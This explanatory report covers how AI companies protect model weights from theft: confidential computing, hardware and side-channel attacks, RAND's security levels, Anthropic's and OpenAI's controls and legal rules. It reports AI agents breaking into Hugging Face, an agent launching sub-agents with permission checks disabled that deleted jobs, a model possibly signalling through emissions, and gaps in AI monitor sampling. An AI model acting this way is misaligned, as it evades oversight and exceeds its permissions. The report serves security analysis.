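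Nvidia's H100 first shipped with built-in support for confidential computing in 2023. In its 2024 study, RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production, though the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. Google announced confidential cloud machines with H100s in May 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in March 2026. The chips' protection depends on a sealed area in the main processor, so a flaw there can expose the GPU. A dishonest host might also leak data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Checking the order of operations or approving only large, fixed sequences would prevent this, but the SL5 draft lists whether either is practical as an open question.

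### Attacks on the hardware

*Confidential Inference Systems* assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the sealed area. Researchers have broken several versions of the hardware from that position.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Glitching attack on AMD chips, 2021 | Physical access to a chip and cheap equipment | Keys that sign attestations, and customers' data |
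| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | A device between the memory and its slot, on machines with DDR4 memory | Secrets in protected memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | A similar device on newer DDR5 machines, and control of the operating system | Intel's attestation key, secrets on AMD machines, and trust in Nvidia's GPU attestation |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | Software only, on AMD's EPYC Milan chips | The root secret behind the chip's attestation key |

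The three attacks of 2025 exploited a shortcut in how processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore tell when a value repeats and, for data with few possible values, build a dictionary to decode it. Fixing this requires new hardware. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write.

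TEE.fail took about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and the device costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk. Unmitigated Risk reports that the attack exposed attestation keys from both Intel and AMD, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) lists only Intel's keys and describes the AMD result as a way to spy on protected programs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack could extract private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, even with AMD's extra protection turned on. The attack also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on sealed areas on the main processor, according to SecurityWeek.

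For model weights, a stolen attestation key is worse than a brief look at protected memory. A thief can use it to sign a false statement that approved software is running, and the key service may then send the key that decrypts the weights to a machine he controls. He might not have to touch the provider's hardware. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) showed that an attacker could extract a key from an AMD chip he had bought himself and use it against customers on other machines. A provider can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from chips on its own list.

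Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope and said it had no plans to provide a fix. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and reported that software defences would probably be expensive. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD has since begun to exclude fewer physical attacks.

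Chip makers can reasonably exclude physical attacks if nobody hostile can reach the machine. *TEE Anchor* similarly argues that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the device. But a bribed technician already works inside the building, and three minutes alone with a server may be enough. Confidential computing therefore depends on the two-person rule and the ban on devices to prevent these attacks. RAND would go further and accept only sealed hardware that withstands physical attack, which neither Intel nor AMD claims to provide.

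Guards do not help against attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* shows that an attacker can run code on the security processor inside an EPYC Milan chip and then read out the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. This threatens the main promise of confidential computing, that someone who controls the server's software cannot read the data. The attack has been demonstrated only on Milan, an older generation of AMD's server chips. Unmitigated Risk also lists earlier attacks, including HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by watching changes in encrypted memory.

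### Leaks through power and radio waves

Computers also leak information through the electricity they use and the radio waves they give off. RAND cites experiments in which researchers recovered encryption keys from a computer's electromagnetic emissions and its sounds. Such a leak could give a thief the key to an encrypted copy of the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might vary a machine's emissions to send messages. Their standard calls for shielded rooms and filtered power. It also calls for the machines that hold the weights to sit in shielded racks that cut signal power by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold. They are not sure that the racks need this much shielding.

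### The cost to research

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow research. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND notes that many existing tools for finding bugs and studying a model's inner workings need full access to the weights, so they would break its rules. It also doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass the review required at RAND's fourth security level.

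If every change had to wait 24 hours, a researcher who tries five ideas a day, each building on the last, would take five days to do one day's work. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the SL5 draft does not allow its guarded zones to connect directly over a network. Protecting research ideas as strictly as weights would be even more burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to require limits on remote work, travel and communication, and possibly years of preparation with government support. A company that accepts these restrictions while its rivals do not could lose the lead that made its weights worth stealing.

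The opposing argument is that companies left to themselves will underinvest in security, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem. Thiergart and colleagues also expect the most valuable models to earn more by doing research inside the company than by serving customers, which would make it easier to cut them off from the internet.

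Their compromise is to prepare for the highest security level now and decide later whether to adopt it. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described the goal as giving American AI companies that option within three years. The SL5 draft now aims for companies to have the option in 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to design, so a company that waits for an emergency will not have them ready. Delaying the switch partly answers the objection about speed, because researchers would not have to work under the strictest rules until the company judged the danger serious enough. However, switching would not recover weights that had already been stolen.

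The inference servers that handle customer requests are the easiest place to start. Each server keeps running the same program, which takes in text and sends out tokens, so the provider can seal it, restrict access to it and delay changes to its software without slowing down most researchers. Research is harder to protect because the work keeps changing and the tools often need the weights themselves. Sealing the inference servers won't stop a dishonest employee from taking an ordinary copy of the same weights left on a research cluster.

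## Expert ratings and what providers say they do

Sealed servers, outbound limits and replay checks each stop some thieves, but customers and governments also want to know whether a company's defences as a whole would stop a particular attacker. The evidence for this comes from expert ratings and from what companies publish about themselves.

### RAND's five attackers

Most of the debate uses the scale RAND published in 2024. It first sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

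| Class | Typical attacker | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

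The five security levels match the five classes, so a company at SL3 should be able to withstand class 3. RAND concedes that a single scale is a simplification, because money, skill and existing access do not always go together. Insiders fit the scale badly because a bribed administrator, for example, may have no budget or hacking skill but already have a key to the server room.

RAND then listed 38 routes to the weights in nine groups. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, forgotten copies of the weights, wiretaps, break-ins, tampered supplies, bribery and planted job candidates. RAND included a route if it found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

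The 38 attack methods do not include hiding weights in a model's answers. Most are ways of gaining access, and the two that use a customer's account, model extraction and distillation, do not require a compromised server. The ratings are therefore of little use for estimating how long a thief would need to send the weights out through customer traffic.

### How the experts scored the routes

RAND asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack route in a single operation. In the study's press release, RAND (2024) gives the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software, where an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of succeeding and the most capable state more than 80%.

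RAND showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where they could argue with one another. The published scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion. They are not averages, because some experts gave ranges or only comments. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. If nobody challenged a score, the experts may all have agreed with it, or none of them may have looked at it closely.

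The scores also assume a victim with only basic security, equivalent to SL1, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against a company at SL3. Multiplying them doesn't give the chance of a complete theft, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, and each score already accounts for whether the attacker could complete the earlier steps.

RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels. A defence against a route enters the scale at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that route. A score of 1 can still mean that a single operation has a nearly 20% chance of success. If ten groups each had a 10% chance, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. A company that met every SL3 requirement could therefore still lose its weights if enough class 3 attackers tried to steal them.

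### Where the experts disagreed

Experts differed little on ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but widely on physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks, bribery, side channels (leaks through things like power use), and what states can do. They agreed that insiders are a major risk and that nobody knows how feasible the AI-specific attacks are.

The ratings are therefore least reliable at the top of the scale, the part that matters most to a company with a leading model. RAND thinks they may be too optimistic there. Several government specialists told RAND that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that has already paid for its hacking tools can use them on one more target at little extra cost, so estimates based on the full cost of an attack make it look harder than it is.

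RAND presents the levels as guidelines, not as a pass-or-fail standard, so two assessors who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether a company with a few gaps has reached SL3.

### Where outbound limits sit on the scale

Outbound limits get stricter as security levels rise. RAND calls for quotas on staff accounts at SL3 and a yearly cap enforced by hardware at SL4. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also requires a rate limit enforced by hardware, in control SC-7(10).

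A provider can therefore have a working outbound limit and still be far from SL4, and readers can learn little from a company document that mentions a limit without giving a number.

### Anthropic's limits and its insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections that it calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the standard is Anthropic's own. It is meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

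In its report on the change, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls and singled out its "preliminary" outbound limits as more unusual and experimental than the rest. Setting them had forced the company to learn how data left its systems, which helped its security staff spot and respond to intrusions. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It also described the limits as preparation for a time when it might have to cut the weights off from outside networks altogether. It gave no figure for the limit.

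That month Anthropic also changed which insiders the standard covers. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. "Sophisticated" here means anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers a salesperson but not an engineer who runs the inference servers.

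Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the standard is meant to stop models from helping large numbers of people make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get unguarded access by tricking the model than by stealing it. Second, the other danger it considered, an AI system sabotaging the company's research from within, doesn't require theft.

The first reason holds only if stolen weights stay with the thief. Meta's LLaMA weights spread further than that, and a single employee with access could likewise give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic does have a control that works against such employees. Anyone who wants access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

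It is also unclear whether people who work for the cloud companies count as insiders. Anthropic's customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at those three companies. The standard excludes their staff if they count as insiders with access, but if they count as a rival's spies, Anthropic has promised to withstand attacks from people whose employer may operate the machines running Claude. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but the partners' own staff have to carry these out.

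### Ten controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on the weights, most of them meant to keep a thief out. The last column of the table gives an assessment of which would still hinder a thief who had already taken over an inference server, the case studied in most of the research.

| Control | Does it still help after the server falls? |
|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Yes |
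| Approval by a second employee | No, because the server already holds the weights |
| Only approved software on staff devices | No |
| Physical security keys for logging in | No |
| Only approved devices can reach the weights | No |
| Weights cannot be saved to outside cloud storage | Partly, by blocking the easiest way out |
| Hourly log-in for powerful accounts | No |
| Separation of networks | Partly, by keeping the thief from other systems |
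| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Partly, if the theft looks unusual |
| Requests refused from unapproved locations | No |

By February, Anthropic no longer called the outbound limits preliminary. It claimed only that they make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", whereas in 2025 it had hoped they would make one very difficult. It again gave no rate, so outsiders cannot use the formulas to calculate how long a theft would take under its limit.

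Anthropic's list of notable controls does not mention replay checks, which its staff helped to develop, or confidential computing, for which it co-wrote a design. The list does not include every control, so Anthropic may use either without saying so. An unannounced replay check would have some advantages, since a thief who did not expect it would take fewer precautions, but customers and governments could not give the company credit for it.

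### Changes during 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded thieves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that most teams had met their targets by early summer.

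Two of the changes bear directly on weight theft. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic that it hasn't deliberately allowed. This closes forgotten routes out of the clusters, but the route that carries answers to customers stays open.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company also started two research projects in April on what it calls "moonshot" security. The programme aims to find unconventional ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers.

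Anthropic published its second risk report in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, says the report again lists ten controls and again excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer, itself included, could withstand such attackers. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six, so readers cannot tell whether the outbound limits are among them. When Anthropic commissions an outside review of a risk report, its policy asks the reviewer to state publicly whether the redactions are justified.

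Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Also, as companies check customers more strictly and hide more of their models' reasoning, copying a model through its answers (distillation) becomes more expensive, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

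### What the monitoring missed

Anthropic's two reports include rare measured results for a system that monitors insiders, in this case AI agents. In February the company described an AI supervisor that reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands that agents made for more than 90% of its employees. In tests on staged misconduct, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 attempts in one set, 98% of 46 in another and all 37 in a third.

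These rates apply only to activity that the supervisor sees. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitors reviewed 0.2% of one category of internal traffic in August, and all the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk occurred in that category. If the sampling is random, an agent that made 100 requests in that category would have an 18% chance of having at least one reviewed.

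In another case, an employee not covered by the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, a sign that copying a file would not have left.

An outsider's tip exposed a third incident in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and one of the company's most capable models was accessible for about two of those weeks. Anthropic closed the flaw within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. As with Google and Ding, the company acted quickly once it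 knew but did not find the problem itself.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's recent changes also followed misconduct by its own agents, some of which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company then paused the use of its leading models on research clusters for tasks that could run code. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was raising security standards for the places where it trains and tests models, and that this had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

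These measures are meant to contain agents, but they would also make it harder for an agent, or a person using one, to copy weights from a research cluster. They are less relevant to the servers that handle customer requests.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that Reuters could not verify the report.

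Neither Free Press Journal nor Protothema, a Greek news site, names the assessors or describes their method, so the ratings are hard to judge on their own. They fit what Anthropic says about itself, though. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand dishonest employees, but Anthropic's ASL-3 does not aim to protect against employees who can reach the weights. A company that did only what ASL-3 requires would therefore fall slightly short of SL3.

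Neither company disputed the ratings in the replies these outlets carried. Anthropic said defending against advanced state attackers needed more investment and government cooperation. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report, a spokesperson added that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of staff to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

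Two days earlier, the US National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some forms of encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Anyone who stole the weights of a model that can make such discoveries might be able to repeat them. The weights could also be exposed if one of the affected encryption methods protects their key on its way to a sealed server. A thief could record the encrypted message carrying the key and decrypt it later.

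### SL4 as a recommendation

Anthropic recommends more security in its policy than it has promised to provide. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it says the industry would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It also says that, once AI can automate research, even employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, should be unable to use the models to cause a catastrophe.

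Since February 2026 Anthropic has treated these as recommendations for the whole industry rather than its own commitments. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to meet the recommendations only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong protections too.

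The argument is weaker for weight security than for other kinds of safety. A company that protects its weights better than its rivals keeps its lead, so it gains something even if they don't follow. But the protection may slow its research, and a thief who finds one company too hard to steal from can turn to a less careful rival with a similar model.

### What the law requires

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The existing rules mostly require them to explain what they do.

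California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from being changed or transferred by people inside or outside the company, but it sets no security level. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, asks them to state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with both.

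SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The law would not require a developer to report a thief who copied a model and used it quietly, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that no thefts have happened. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for new legislation that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt.
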